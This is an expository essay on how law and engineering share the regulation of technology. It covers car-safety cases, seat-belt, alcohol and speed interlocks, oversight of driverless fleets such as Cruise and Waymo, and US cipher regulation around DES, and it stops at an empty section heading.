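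In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), Philip Schemel sued General Motors for building and advertising a car that could go about 115 miles an hour. A Chevrolet Impala traveling at that speed had run into the back of the car he was in. The Seventh Circuit majority, relying on *Evans*, said that a manufacturer need not guard against "grossly careless misuse" and that safety standards were a matter for the legislature. But the vehicle act that Congress had passed the year before did not set a maximum speed for cars.

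Judge Roger Kiley, who had also dissented in *Evans*, thought a jury should decide. He wrote that General Motors had chosen the car's top speed deliberately and knew that some drivers would use it. The company answered that drivers needed reserve power for passing and that reserve power reduced strain on the engine. Kiley accepted that a jury might agree with the company, or might worry about ambulances and police cars.

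A court that ordered a cap on cars' speed would have been making a rule about use, because the cap would limit what drivers could do with their cars. A collapsing steering column imposes no such limit. The reasoning in *Larsen* therefore supports Schemel less than it first seems to, even though reckless speeding is as foreseeable as a collision.

That difficulty does not explain the neglect of pedestrians, because a softer car front does not restrict anyone's driving. The regulators also had the authority to act, because the vehicle act required them to protect the public, which includes pedestrians, from unreasonable risk of injury in accidents.

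Progress on safety standards was still slow. In January 2021 the Center for Study of Responsive Law reported that NHTSA had yet to issue a standard for vehicle exteriors that protect pedestrians and cyclists, although the European Union already had one. The center reported that deaths and injuries among pedestrians and cyclists had risen 50 percent in ten years, compared with 7 percent for all other traffic deaths. It campaigns for stricter rules, and its figures don't measure how much of the increase came from vehicle design.

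The division between federal and state law makes such a delay harder to correct. A state can lower a speed limit, build a safer crossing or prosecute a careless driver. But federal law limits its power to set vehicle standards, so if high, rigid hoods are killing pedestrians, the state generally has to wait for NHTSA to act.

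## Cars that enforce traffic rules on their drivers

By the early 1970s American cars had seat belts, but most people did not fasten them. The laws of 1966 had given federal regulators authority over the design of belts but left rules about wearing them largely to the states, none of which yet required adults to buckle up. NHTSA tried to increase belt use with an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts.

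### The 1974 seat belt interlock

NHTSA planned to require airbags or automatic belts, which protect people without any action on their part. In the meantime, according to the LSU Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001), manufacturers could install either automatic belts or an ignition interlock, and they chose the interlock, which stops a car from starting until someone meets a condition.

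The seat-belt interlock rule took effect in August 1973, for 1974 models. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the car started only if the driver was in the seat and the belts were either latched or pulled out by more than four inches, and a warning sounded if anyone unbuckled during the trip. Drivers had beaten earlier warning systems by leaving the belt fastened behind the seat or by knotting it so that it stayed pulled out, and the interlock was supposed to defeat both tricks. But it could sense only belts and weight, so a heavy bag of groceries on the front passenger seat could count as an unbelted passenger and keep the car from starting.

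Belt use rose in the new cars, although many owners disconnected the interlock and others wrote to Congress. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw says that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre," when President Nixon forced out the prosecutor investigating Watergate.

In October 1974, U.S. Congress' *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) barred NHTSA from requiring seat belt interlocks. The same act made manufacturers repair safety defects for free. Under the old wording, which the U.S. Code preserves in a note, a federal standard also could not let manufacturers use an interlock to comply, and warning buzzers could last only eight seconds. Manufacturers could still sell interlocks. In 2012 Congress dropped the buzzer limit and let standards accept interlocks again as a way to comply, but the current U.S. Code's *Nonuse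 of safety belts* still forbids standards from requiring them.

A columnist for The Detroit Bureau later called the interlock a good idea ahead of its time, blamed its failure partly on a lead time of only six months, and estimated that its loss led to about 175,000 deaths over 35 years. That estimate is too high if owners would have kept disconnecting the device.

In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts, and nearly every other state followed. These laws required the same behavior as the interlock but enforced it with occasional fines, so a driver could still move a car across a parking lot without buckling up. Many legislatures started with a weak law and strengthened it once people were used to belts. Anderson and colleagues found that the stronger laws reduced deaths among vehicle occupants. The interlock did not last long enough for a comparable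 estimate.

### Alcohol interlocks for convicted drivers

Interlocks came back as a penalty for drunk driving. The driver blows into a handset before starting the car, and a sensor estimates their blood alcohol. If the reading is above a set level, usually well below the legal limit for driving, the car won't start. The driver has to give more samples during the trip, because a sober friend could have given the first one. If the driver fails a later test, the device records the failure and may sound the horn, but it does not stop a moving car.

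Interlocks greatly reduce repeat drunk driving while they are installed. Elder and colleagues (2011), reviewing 15 studies, found that drivers with interlocks had a median of 67 percent fewer new arrests for drunk driving than comparison groups, most of whom had suspended licenses. After the devices were removed, the two groups reoffended at similar rates. Interlocks therefore seem to prevent drunk driving without changing the driver's habits. In many of the programs, few eligible offenders installed an interlock, so those who did may have been unusually cooperative.

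Studies of state laws partly avoid that problem because they count deaths across a whole state. Kaufman and Wiebe (2016) found 15 percent fewer deaths in alcohol-involved crashes in states that required interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving than in states with weaker rules. McGinty and colleagues (2017) estimated a 7 percent reduction in fatal crashes involving a driver over the legal limit. Both results could partly reflect other measures those states took against drunk driving.

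The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving gives a much larger number. Its *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) counts blocked attempts rather than separate trips. One person may have tried several times in an evening, so the number of drunk trips prevented was probably smaller.

### A detector in every new car

Interlocks are required only for drivers the police have already caught driving drunk. In 2021 Congress went further and directed NHTSA, in section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, to require technology in all new passenger vehicles that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The system may monitor how the person drives, measure their blood alcohol, or do both. It must work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any action by the people in the car, so a breathalyzer handset would not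 qualify.

The final rule was due by November 15, 2024. NHTSA asked the public for information in January 2024 but missed the deadline. The act allows up to three more years if a standard can't yet meet the requirements of the 1966 vehicle law.

NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, explains the delay. A public-private program has worked on breath and touch sensors since 2008, but no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is at the legal limit of 0.08 percent. Most camera systems look for drowsiness or inattention. NHTSA also needs a repeatable test, so it has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. The agency still has to decide what a car should do if it detects impairment during a drive, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

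The hardest problem is that detectors make mistakes. NHTSA puts the number of driving trips in the United States at 227 billion a year, or about 622 million a day. It also cites a federal estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about 348,000 a day. Nearly all trips are therefore sober, so even a very accurate detector would stop many sober people. In the table, the assumed error rate is the same for sober and impaired drivers.

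| Error rate | Sober trips blocked per day | Impaired trips missed per day | Share of blocked trips that were sober |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2 million | 3,480 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 622,000 | 348 | 64% |
| 0.01% | 62,000 | 35 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 6,200 | 3 | 2% |

At 99.9 percent accuracy, nearly two out of three blocked drivers would be sober, and the detector would block about 227 million trips by sober drivers a year. NHTSA says this accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, which is well below what its own trip count implies. The agency knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to 99.9 percent.

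A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If a detector with a 0.1 percent error rate blocked only drivers who failed twice, it would stop about 622 sober trips a day, while the number of impaired trips it missed would double to about 700. But errors are often not independent. A sensor that misreads someone's breath because of a medical condition will probably do so again a minute later and the next morning.

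Crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30 percent of all traffic deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, estimates that the technology would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year. At the 0.1 percent error rate, it would block about 23,000 sober trips for each life saved. Some people would accept that, particularly if most of the blocked drivers lost only a few minutes. Others would object that it could leave someone stranded, such as a nurse outside a hospital at night.

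Opponents of the mandate call the technology a "kill switch." In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against Thomas Massie's amendment to withhold money for the rule, with 57 Republicans joining nearly all the Democrats, according to Carscoops. In May, *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (Burlison, 2026) proposed repealing section 24220. The House Appropriations Committee then voted 34 to 27 for a spending bill that would block funds for the rule but let the Transportation Department study the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026). By late October NHTSA had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate.

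### Intelligent speed assistance

Intelligent speed assistance detects the speed limit by reading road signs with a camera, looking up the car's satellite position on a digital map, or both. It then warns the driver or reduces engine power.

The European Union has required such a system in all new cars since July 2024, under a 2019 regulation. Manufacturers can choose a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or automatic speed control. The driver can override any of these by pressing harder on the accelerator, or switch the system off until the next time the car starts.

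How well a car enforces the speed limit depends a good deal on whether the driver can override it. Lai and Carsten (2012), in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation deliver?*, reported on British trials in which 79 people drove cars that kept to the limit unless overridden. Speeding fell, especially at the highest speeds. But drivers tended to override the system on the roads where it was most needed, and those who stood to gain most overrode it most often.

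American states have mostly aimed the technology at those drivers. Virginia was the first to put such a program fully into effect, on July 1, 2026. Virginia judges may order a limiter for people convicted of reckless driving, which includes going 20 mph over the limit or faster than 85 mph on any road. They must order one for people convicted of driving above 100 mph, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (2026), though the Royal Examiner notes an exception if the court suspends the license entirely. The basic period is 60 days to six months. AutoGuide's *Virginia's New Law Can Put Speed Limiting Devices In Your Personal Car* reports a five-year period for people with four convictions for street racing or exhibition driving.

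Virginia's device is much stricter than the European minimum. It uses satellite positioning and a map, and it can hold back the engine but can't brake or shut it off. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) explains that the driver can go 5 mph over the limit for 30 seconds, twice each time the car is started, for merging or emergencies. About 100 drivers had received a device by early November. Some reported that it located them on the wrong road, which could hold a car to 35 mph on a highway with a 65 mph limit. The program is still too small and new to show whether it reduces deaths.

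Washington, New Mexico, Georgia, Illinois and Maryland are setting up similar programs. New York State has authorized New York City to require limiters on cars that collect 16 or more speed-camera violations in a year. Owners who refuse could lose their registration, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). The group Families for Safe Streets says such cars are twice as likely to be in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone. That is a reason to single them out, but it doesn't show that a limiter would remove the extra risk. New York's scheme depends on the car's record, whereas Virginia's depends on a driver's conviction. A camera that photographs license plates may not show who was driving, so a family could be required to install a limiter because one member speeds.

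### Autonomy, privacy, error and equal treatment

The objection from personal freedom is stronger for seat belts than for alcohol or speed. An unbelted driver mostly endangers themselves, but a drunk or speeding driver also endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Even so, a fine leaves people able to break a rule and answer for it afterward, and breaking it is sometimes right, as when a driver is fleeing a wildfire. Virginia's override allows for this, but 5 mph for 30 seconds would do little to help a driver escape. A more generous override would be more useful in an emergency but would also make habitual speeding easier.

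If a car shuts down because of how someone is driving, Massie asked in a post that WCCS Radio quotes, "how will you appeal your roadside conviction?" A blocked trip is not a conviction, since the driver gets no fine or criminal record. But the complaint has some force, because a driver whom the police wrongly accuse can contest the charge in court, while no court can give back a shift the driver missed because the car wrongly blocked the trip. Designers could provide a retest or a quick review by a person, but section 24220, as NHTSA quotes it, requires neither.

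MADD (2026) responds to privacy concerns by saying that the 2021 law does not authorize remote shutdown, location tracking or access to personal driving data. That answers the claim that Congress ordered a government kill switch. It doesn't settle what manufacturers may do with a sensor that regularly measures drivers' alcohol levels, because a law that doesn't authorize something doesn't necessarily forbid it. NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it must solve before proposing a rule. Speed limiters that rely on a map raise a different concern because they must track the car's position, though they could do so without storing or sending the data.

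Supporters can also argue that a device treats all drivers alike, while a police officer might let a friend off with a warning, and that it works without officers beside the highway. But its mistakes may repeatedly affect the same people, such as those with a particular illness or those who live beside a badly mapped road. A rule that applied only to new cars would also take many years to reach most drivers.

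### Why devices for convicted drivers met less resistance

Convicted drivers have already had a hearing, and for them a speed limiter is often the lenient option. Hurd reports that Virginia offenders who could choose between a limiter and a license restricted to commuting tended to pick the limiter. Supporters of the program also say it lets people keep their jobs. For all other drivers, a mandatory limiter is only a restriction, because it doesn't replace a harsher penalty.

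Aiming at known offenders also makes the errors easier to accept. Suppose a convicted driver has been drinking on one trip in a hundred. About 91 percent of the times a detector with 99.9 percent accuracy blocked the car, the driver would have been drinking, compared with 36 percent for drivers in general, even though the hardware could be identical. An offender can also be told to blow into a tube, so engineers don't need a passive sensor.

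Politics probably matters too. Few voters expect to be caught driving at 100 mph, but every buyer of a 1974 car had to deal with the interlock from the first day. Europe's speed rule also applies to everyone who buys a new car, yet it survived, perhaps because drivers can turn the system off. Resistance seems strongest when a device is both universal and hard to refuse. But this pattern is based on a handful of cases from different countries and decades, and the impaired-driving mandate only partly fits it. The House voted in January 2026 to keep the mandate's funding, and NHTSA blames the delay on immature technology.

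Devices for offenders also keep engineering and law more separate. In Virginia the legislature defines the offense, a judge decides who gets a limiter, and the agency that runs the alcohol interlock program supervises the drivers. The manufacturer has to make the limiter work. If every car had a detector, no judge would be involved, so NHTSA would have to decide in a technical standard how much evidence is enough to stop someone from driving.

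## Automated driving, where the vehicle is also the driver

The laws of 1966 put a federal agency in charge of vehicle design and left the regulation of drivers largely to the states. If a person drives past a stopped school bus, the police can fine that person without examining the car. If software does it, the fault lies in the product, and other cars running the same software may well repeat it. The company can correct the whole fleet with an update, but an update can also introduce a new fault into every car.

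SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person has to watch the road and remains the driver. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within certain areas or conditions and must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, operates Level 4 robotaxis.

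### The 2016 letter to Google

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how a car without a steering wheel or pedals could meet federal standards. The rules defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and nobody in Google's car would fit that description. Google wanted to leave the controls out because passengers might override the software and make the car less safe.

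NHTSA (2016) agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver, meaning "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving." But this did not make the car legal. The brake standard required a foot control, which the software could not use. Another standard required warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA accepted that the software could count as that driver, but had no way to test whether it detected the lights. American manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA checks them by testing, so NHTSA could not enforce a requirement it had no test for. It told Google that some rules would have to change and that exemptions might help in the meantime. It did not propose changing the brake standard until June 2026.

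The letter interpreted equipment standards for one design. It did not settle who should get a speeding ticket or compensate a victim, and it did not examine whether the software drove well.

### Permits, exemptions and crash reports

States filled part of that gap with permits. Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a company must test its vehicles first with a safety driver and then without one, and light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each phase. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV, which licenses human drivers, therefore now reviews engineering as well.

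Federal exemptions are for cars that lack equipment the standards require. The manufacturer generally has to show that its design is at least as safe, and the main type of exemption covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would raise that limit to 90,000. Waymo's Jaguars kept their steering wheels and pedals, so they needed no exemption, and no federal agency had to approve their driving software before they carried passengers.

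NHTSA instead relies heavily on learning about problems after vehicles are on the road. Since June 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance.

### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement with the company, the Cruise car braked but hit the pedestrian, who fell underneath it. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged them about 20 feet. Cruise explained in its recall filing that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over, which is often the right response to a minor crash.

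Four public bodies took action against Cruise:

| Body | Action | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended its driverless permits on October 24, 2023 | Unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Fined it $112,500 in 2024 | Its conduct after the crash |
| NHTSA | Imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of reporting in September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports |
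| Federal prosecutors | Agreed to defer prosecution in return for $500,000 | A false record given to NHTSA |

Only the California DMV stopped the cars from driving themselves, and it took 22 days to do so. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave the cars' performance and the company's misrepresentation as reasons. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. It later halted driverless service nationwide and, according to Chapman's *NHTSA* (2024), recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software.

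NHTSA penalized Cruise over its written reports. The day after the crash, the company gave the agency a video that included the dragging, but it left the dragging out of its written report that day and out of another a week later. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced the criminal settlement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

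The three public penalties came to about $2.1 million, far less than the $8 million to $12 million that General Motors reportedly paid the injured pedestrian (SFist, 2024). The company stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

The settlement also required Cruise to send NHTSA a report every 90 days on its software updates and its cars' known traffic violations, including those that had not led to a citation. States keep similar records on human drivers when they put points on licenses, but here the federal vehicle regulator was keeping them for a fleet.

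### Waymo and stopped school buses

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the interaction between the new predictions and that feature could cause a car that had stopped for a school bus to wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

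A state permit granted before August would not have protected against the fault, which by Waymo's account first appeared with that month's release. Waymo traced the first known case to September 22. Its engineers found the cause in October, and it updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It filed the recall on December 10, after finishing the repair, and had no owners to notify because it owned every car.

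The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children traveled to and from school. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cited the district's count and asked whether Waymo had complied or fixed the software. The violations were of state and city traffic law on how drivers should behave near a school bus, but federal defect law provided the means of getting the software repaired. NHTSA can pursue a safety defect even if a car meets every federal equipment standard, and Waymo's recall report did not list a standard that its cars had broken.

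The violations continued after the fix. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, in Transport Topics, reports that five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 to reassure it about the update. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

A case on January 12, 2026 had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gave preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin before any other car did and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the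 extended stop arms. Updating the car's software would not correct the assistant's mistake, but Waymo could change the assistant's training, the video feed or how much the car relies on the answer.

Five human drivers also passed the school bus that a Waymo car passed. Waymo says that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true, but a court would not excuse a human driver who passed a bus just because other drivers do it more often.

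On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update could still have lowered the monthly rate of violations, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the update was much longer. The public can't check this because NHTSA has not disclosed the total number of incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

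The NTSB can recommend changes but not enforce them. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### How police cite a car with no driver

A parking ticket goes to a vehicle's owner, so a driverless car can get one. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. They don't seem to have changed Waymo's behavior much, since it got almost as many tickets in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, though it may also have had more cars on the street.

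In California, police could issue citations for moving violations, such as illegal turns, only to a human driver. When San Bruno police stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to cite and could only report the problem to the company.

Since July 1, 2026, California police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may first tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then either leaves it where the registration papers are kept or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

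The notice carries no fine, as the car news site Wheelfront points out. The DMV investigates and decides what the company must fix, and if the company can't fix it, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit (The Washington Times, 2026, quoting the department). For a large company, this is probably a better deterrent than a fine of a few hundred dollars, if the DMV follows up. An investigation of one car's illegal turn could lead to a correction in thousands of cars, whereas a human driver who gets a ticket can still do the same thing the next day.

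The DMV has already restricted a company's driving. On November 5, 2026, three Waymos entered a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo had paused its freeway service in May after similar construction-zone incidents, filed a federal recall and then resumed. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety," according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in every state, although the order applied only in California.

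### Britain and Germany

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before a car may legally drive itself, a manufacturer or software developer must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for keeping it safe and lawful. The government must write safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but they must still insure it and take over when it gives them a proper warning. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

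The British regulator can order the company to change its cars, fine it or withdraw its authorization. The act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously hurt as a result. The British system is clearer than the American one, but the government did not plan to put it fully into effect until the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of how it works.

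Germany's 2021 law gives separate duties to the manufacturer, the vehicle's keeper and a human "technical supervisor." The manufacturer must show that the car can drive itself within traffic law, and authorities approve both the vehicle and the area where it operates. The keeper maintains the car and generally must compensate victims even when not at fault, as with an ordinary car. The technical supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly but must be able to shut the car off remotely. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must come to a safe stop and propose a maneuver for the supervisor to approve.

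Under the German law, a car that can't avoid endangering someone's life may not choose between people by personal characteristics such as age or sex. Legislators made that moral choice, and engineers have to build it into the car.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury, according to Potter. Such figures come from comparing crash rates over the same distance:

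Reduction = 1 − (driverless crashes per million miles ÷ human crashes per million miles)

Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, published a study in 2025 of 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove in four cities without a human driver. They compared the cars' crash rates with estimates for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death were 85 percent less frequent for the Waymo cars. The researchers had to adjust the human figures because people don't report every minor crash, but underreporting matters less for serious crashes.

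Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re reached a similar result by studying insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had two liability claims for bodily injury, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo took part in both studies, but Swiss Re has its own reason to estimate claim rates accurately.

These data are good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people on the streets where they drove. They provide little evidence about deaths, which are rare. At the 2019 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause fewer than one death on average in 56.7 million miles. If a fleet's true death rate per mile is r, the probability that it drives m miles without a death is e^(−rm). At the national rate, this probability falls to 5 percent when m is about 272 million. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 272 million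 miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was below the national rate.

The studies also don't cover everything regulators care about. Their results can't be applied to another company's software, and results from surface streets don't show whether a car is safe in a freeway construction zone. If a Waymo wrongly passes a school bus but hits no one, the error doesn't appear in the crash data, although a later software release might repeat it when a child is crossing.

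### Where responsibility went

For robotaxis, responsibility for driving merged with responsibility for the vehicle. Waymo develops the driving software, owns the cars and operates them, so it can't blame a customer when a car runs a red light. Government oversight remained split between federal and state regulators, but NHTSA began to address traffic behavior through its power over defects, and California began to address engineering through its permits. Some responsibility was lost until July 2026, because a California officer who saw a driverless car break a traffic rule had no formal way to act on it.

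Legislatures still set the traffic rules, and engineers make the software comply. Texas, for example, required cars to stop for school buses before Waymo existed. Governing where people go, and why, also remains a separate job, since a robotaxi that drives perfectly could take a burglar to a house. The division-of-labor argument holds for both of these jobs, but it fails for driving itself, because engineers can't call the software safe until they have built in compliance with traffic law.

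This arrangement is easier to oversee because there are few companies, and each can update its fleet remotely and depends on a permit that the state can withdraw. If millions of people owned driverless cars, a state could still restrict the software developer, but it would be harder to take a whole fleet off the road or to get owners to maintain their sensors.

### Why partly automated cars are harder

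A Level 2 car leaves the person legally responsible for driving while giving them less to do. The better the system works, the easier it is to stop paying attention, so better engineering can make the driver worse at supervising it. After a crash, the driver and the manufacturer can each blame the other.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver of a Tesla Model S was using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla argued that this made the driver solely responsible and that no car of that time could have prevented the crash.

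The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to make them watch the road and gave them too much confidence in the system. The jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

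In *Larsen*, a court held that manufacturers must design for foreseeable crashes. The verdict extends that reasoning by holding a manufacturer partly responsible for foreseeable inattention. One jury's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the percentages give engineers little guidance on how closely a car should monitor its driver. Some remedies implied by the lawyers' argument would also restrict use. For example, Tesla could have made Autopilot unavailable outside the highways it was meant for, much as a speed limiter restricts how fast a driver can go.

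NHTSA has treated the same problem as a defect. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers. Four months later the agency opened a query into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had also crashed. Britain's 2024 act addresses what drivers believe, by making it an offense to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself when it is not authorized to do so.

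## Cipher design and export control in the United States

The US government and the users of ciphers often wanted opposite things, whereas police and passengers want much the same thing from a robotaxi's software. A cipher works if nobody can read a message without the key, but the government wanted to keep reading foreigners' messages without it. From the 1970s to 2000, it tried to give American banks and offices good encryption while keeping the best encryption from the rest of the world. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks other countries' codes, had much of the expertise needed for both.

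### Keys and key length

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with a secret value, the key, can unscramble it. The procedure itself is usually public. Computers store the key as a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and anyone can try them one by one:

Time to try every key = 2ⁿ ÷ guesses per second

At a billion guesses a second, the times are as follows. On average an attacker finds the key halfway through.

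| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 3.3 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

A thousand such machines would try every 56-bit key in less than a day. Trying every 128-bit key would still take them hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

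Each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user, so key length made a convenient legal limit. An official could check a single number without studying the cipher, and could set the limit so that an agency with a building full of computers could break the encryption but a petty criminal could not. But computers get faster, so the limit has to keep rising to preserve that gap.

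Key length is also only an upper bound on a cipher's strength. The cipher in newspaper puzzles, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has about as many keys as an 88-bit cipher. People can still solve it by hand from the frequencies of the letters, without searching through the keys.

A limit on key length restricts the same property that makes a cipher safe, whereas brake standards and speed limits for cars govern different quantities.

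### The Data Encryption Standard

Before the 1970s few people outside government used ciphers regularly, so the government hardly needed rules about them (Foley 2019, *Regulating Contested Reality*). Then businesses began to link their computers. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, asked for proposals for a cipher that anyone could use. IBM submitted one, and the bureau, which had little expertise in codes, asked the NSA to help evaluate it. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government approved in 1976.

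DES has a 56-bit key. IBM had used 128 bits in an earlier design, and a Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had convinced the company that a shorter key was adequate. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency had wanted 48 bits, and 56 was a compromise. Searching all 56-bit keys takes 256 times as much work as searching all 48-bit keys.

The NSA was also involved in designing the cipher's internal tables. DES scrambles each block of data in sixteen rounds, and in every round eight tables, called S-boxes, replace short strings of bits with others. The rest of the cipher mostly shuffles and combines bits in ways that an attacker could undo with simple algebra, so the security of DES depends heavily on the contents of the tables. IBM and the NSA would not publish the reasons for their choices, and some outsiders suspected a hidden weakness.

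The tables in DES made the cipher stronger, contrary to what critics had suspected. Around 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small differences between two messages pass through a cipher. It broke several other ciphers easily, but DES held up surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that IBM had known about the method in 1974, built the tables to resist it, and kept quiet at the NSA's request.

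The agency helped close off a mathematical shortcut that any clever researcher might find, and it pushed for a key short enough that someone with a very large budget could search for it. One would expect roughly this from an agency with both jobs, though the documents don't prove that anyone planned it. The advantage didn't last. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two critics of the short key, estimated that a machine costing $20 million could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

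The secrecy also did harm. When Japanese engineers published the cipher FEAL in 1987, they had no way of knowing about differential cryptanalysis, which IBM and the NSA had understood for thirteen years. FEAL turned out to be badly vulnerable to it.

### Publication and standards

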